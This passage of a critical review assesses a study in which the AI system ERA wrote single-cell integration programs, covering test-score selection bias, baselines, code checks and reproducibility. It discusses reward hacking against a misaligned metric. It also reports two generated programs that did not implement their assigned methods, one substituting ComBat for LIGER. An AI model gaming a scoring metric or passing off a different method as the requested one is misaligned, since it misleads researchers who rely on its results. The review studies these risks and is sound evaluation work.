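The tuned methods got far fewer attempts, however. Optuna tried five combinations for every setting, so a method with six settings got 30 attempts, while ERA's three searches produced 1,500 programs. A fairer test would keep tuning each method until its score levelled off, as ERA's searches did. One tuned method also ran out of memory on all six datasets, so its result doesn't show how well it integrates data.

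The most informative baseline is the standard BBKNN package with ComBat applied first, which the researchers tested in a smaller experiment. They scored different combinations of the winning program's steps, three times each, and also replaced ERA's version of BBKNN with the standard package. Applying ComBat first was critical to improving both versions. A biologist could add that step to the standard package with very little code. Any lead the winning program has over this baseline would show what ERA's rewriting contributed, while its lead over ComBat alone also includes the value of combining the two methods.

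ERA still deserves credit for the idea, since its prompt for BBKNN did not mention ComBat. But the model didn't need to invent either part, and it already tended to use ComBat. Two of the three searches without advice produced programs built on ComBat, as did one search instructed to implement a different method.

Only one of the three BBKNN searches led to this combination, and ERA did not introduce ComBat until attempt 429 of 500. With so few searches, the chance that another would find it could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. A single run may not produce the 14%, so anyone repeating the work should plan for several.

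### How much luck the best of 87 may contain

The researchers followed good practice in choosing among replicates without using test scores, but they identified the best of the 87 programs by test score. The test data are therefore held out for each individual program, but not for the choice of the overall winner.

The earlier approximation for the best of N scores gives a rough estimate of the effect. If 87 programs are equally good and their scores vary independently, the best score will be about 2.48 standard deviations above the average. The researchers told a referee that scores vary by around 5% from run to run, but did not say whether this is a standard deviation. The *Nature* paper gives a smaller figure for the same task, about 0.01 on validation scores near 0.65. The table shows the best program's expected lead under three readings of these figures, for the 11 basic methods alone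 and for all 87 programs.

| What the variation means | Standard deviation | Best of 11 | Best of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% is the standard deviation | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 5% is the typical range of three runs | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| The figure of 0.01 is the standard deviation | 1.5% | 2% | 4% |

Run-to-run variation includes real differences as well as noise, because each run produces a different program and some programs are better. Selection could explain most of the 14% in the first case, but that estimate would be too pessimistic because it treats all the variation as noise.

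If real differences between programs have a standard deviation of 4% and noise has one of 3%, the scores have a standard deviation of √(16 + 9) = 5%. Noise then accounts for 9/25 of the variance, so about 4.3 points of the winner's 12-point lead would be luck. Rerunning one finished program with different random numbers would measure part of the noise. The remaining noise comes from having only six datasets, some of which may happen to suit a particular program.

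The 87 programs also differed in quality, and at least seven combinations and two of AI co-scientist's ideas scored below the control that shuffles cells. ComBat was the best of 15 published methods on the same data, so its score may include some luck too. For all these reasons, the table gives a sense of scale, not a correction to subtract from 14%.

The researchers could check whether picking the best of the 87 programs inflated its lead over ComBat, without running any new searches. They would pick the best program using five datasets, record its score on the sixth, and repeat this until each dataset had been left out once. If the average lead stayed near 14%, selection would explain little of it. They should also choose the best published method again each time, using the same five datasets.

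The same reasoning applies to the other counts. If all 87 programs were exactly as good as ComBat, noise alone would put about half of them, 43 or 44, above it. The 40 successes therefore show that ERA can often match the best published method, which is valuable, but the count alone doesn't show that any program is better. The evidence that some are better is the size of the largest gains.

Of the 55 combinations, 24 beat both of the methods they combined. If a combination and its two methods were equally good, the combination would come first a third of the time, or in about 18 cases, so this is only weak evidence that combining methods improves on both. Only nine combinations did worse than both, when chance would again predict about 18, which is a clearer result. Combining two methods therefore looks like a fairly safe way to start a search.

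### What people checked in the code

The researchers also responded to the warning about reward hacking by saying that people must read the code. They said they had done so for the examples in the paper, and that reading the code takes far less time than inventing such methods.

For single-cell data, the preprint includes an expert's notes on 33 programs, three for each basic method. Two did not implement the intended method. One used a different algorithm instead of Scanorama, and the other used ComBat instead of LIGER. Reporting the second program's score as a LIGER result would have misled anyone who wanted to know how well LIGER works, even if the score was correct.

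These notes mainly cover whether the code followed its instructions, not whether it exploited the metric. A program can follow its instructions and still benefit from a flaw in the scoring. The table of notes also leaves out the 55 combinations and the 21 programs based on ideas from other AI systems. Together, these account for 34 of the 40 programs that beat the leaderboard.

The researchers printed the winning program in full, and it is short enough to check independently. It reads the gene measurements and batch labels but never the cell-type labels. It contains no stored answers and no code aimed at a particular dataset. According to a comment in the code, its settings suit datasets of up to about 300,000 cells, although the search sample had only 20,000. This suggests that the prompt mentioned the size of the data, but that information would mainly help the program avoid running out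 of memory.

Reproducing the search is harder. The researchers initially released only the programs that ERA had found. After several referees objected, the researchers supplied a reference version of the search algorithm. One referee ran its basic example easily, and another thought the code sufficient for applying the method to new problems. A third remained "extremely concerned". The release lacked the prompts for each task, the scoring set-up and the code for combining methods, and this referee asked the researchers to release them or explain why they could not. The *Peer Review File* contains no reply to that request.

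Outsiders can check the winning program's score without the missing material by running the program on the public benchmark. But they would need the full system or complete records of every search to find out how often ERA succeeds. The researchers published a browsable record of one search for each scientific problem, which shows how a program developed but not how many other searches failed.

They also told the referees that they had added a limitations section to the paper, covering reward hacking when the metric is misaligned and searches that stop improving. In the supplement, they describe metric design as trial and error, in which the user revises the scoring function when the result misses the scientific goal. That is good advice, but if users revise the metric after seeing results on the test datasets, those datasets become search data, and the next version needs new test datasets.

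### The verdict

There is good evidence that ERA can write integration software that scores as well as the best published methods on datasets it did not use in its search. The search and test data were properly separated, and the winning code shows no sign of cheating. The combination of ComBat and BBKNN probably beats ComBat alone on this benchmark, although some of the 14% improvement may come from choosing the winner by its test score.

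The experiment does not show that the program preserves biology better than its competitors. Neither more datasets from the same benchmark nor a closer reading of the code would settle that. Before adopting the program, a laboratory could test it with two controls. First, it could split one sample, measure the halves on different equipment, and check that the program removes the difference. Second, it could raise the activity of 50 genes by a known amount in half of its donors and check how much of that change remains after integration. If the program passes only the first test, the laboratory can still use it to identify cell types, but should compare patients using the uncorrected data.
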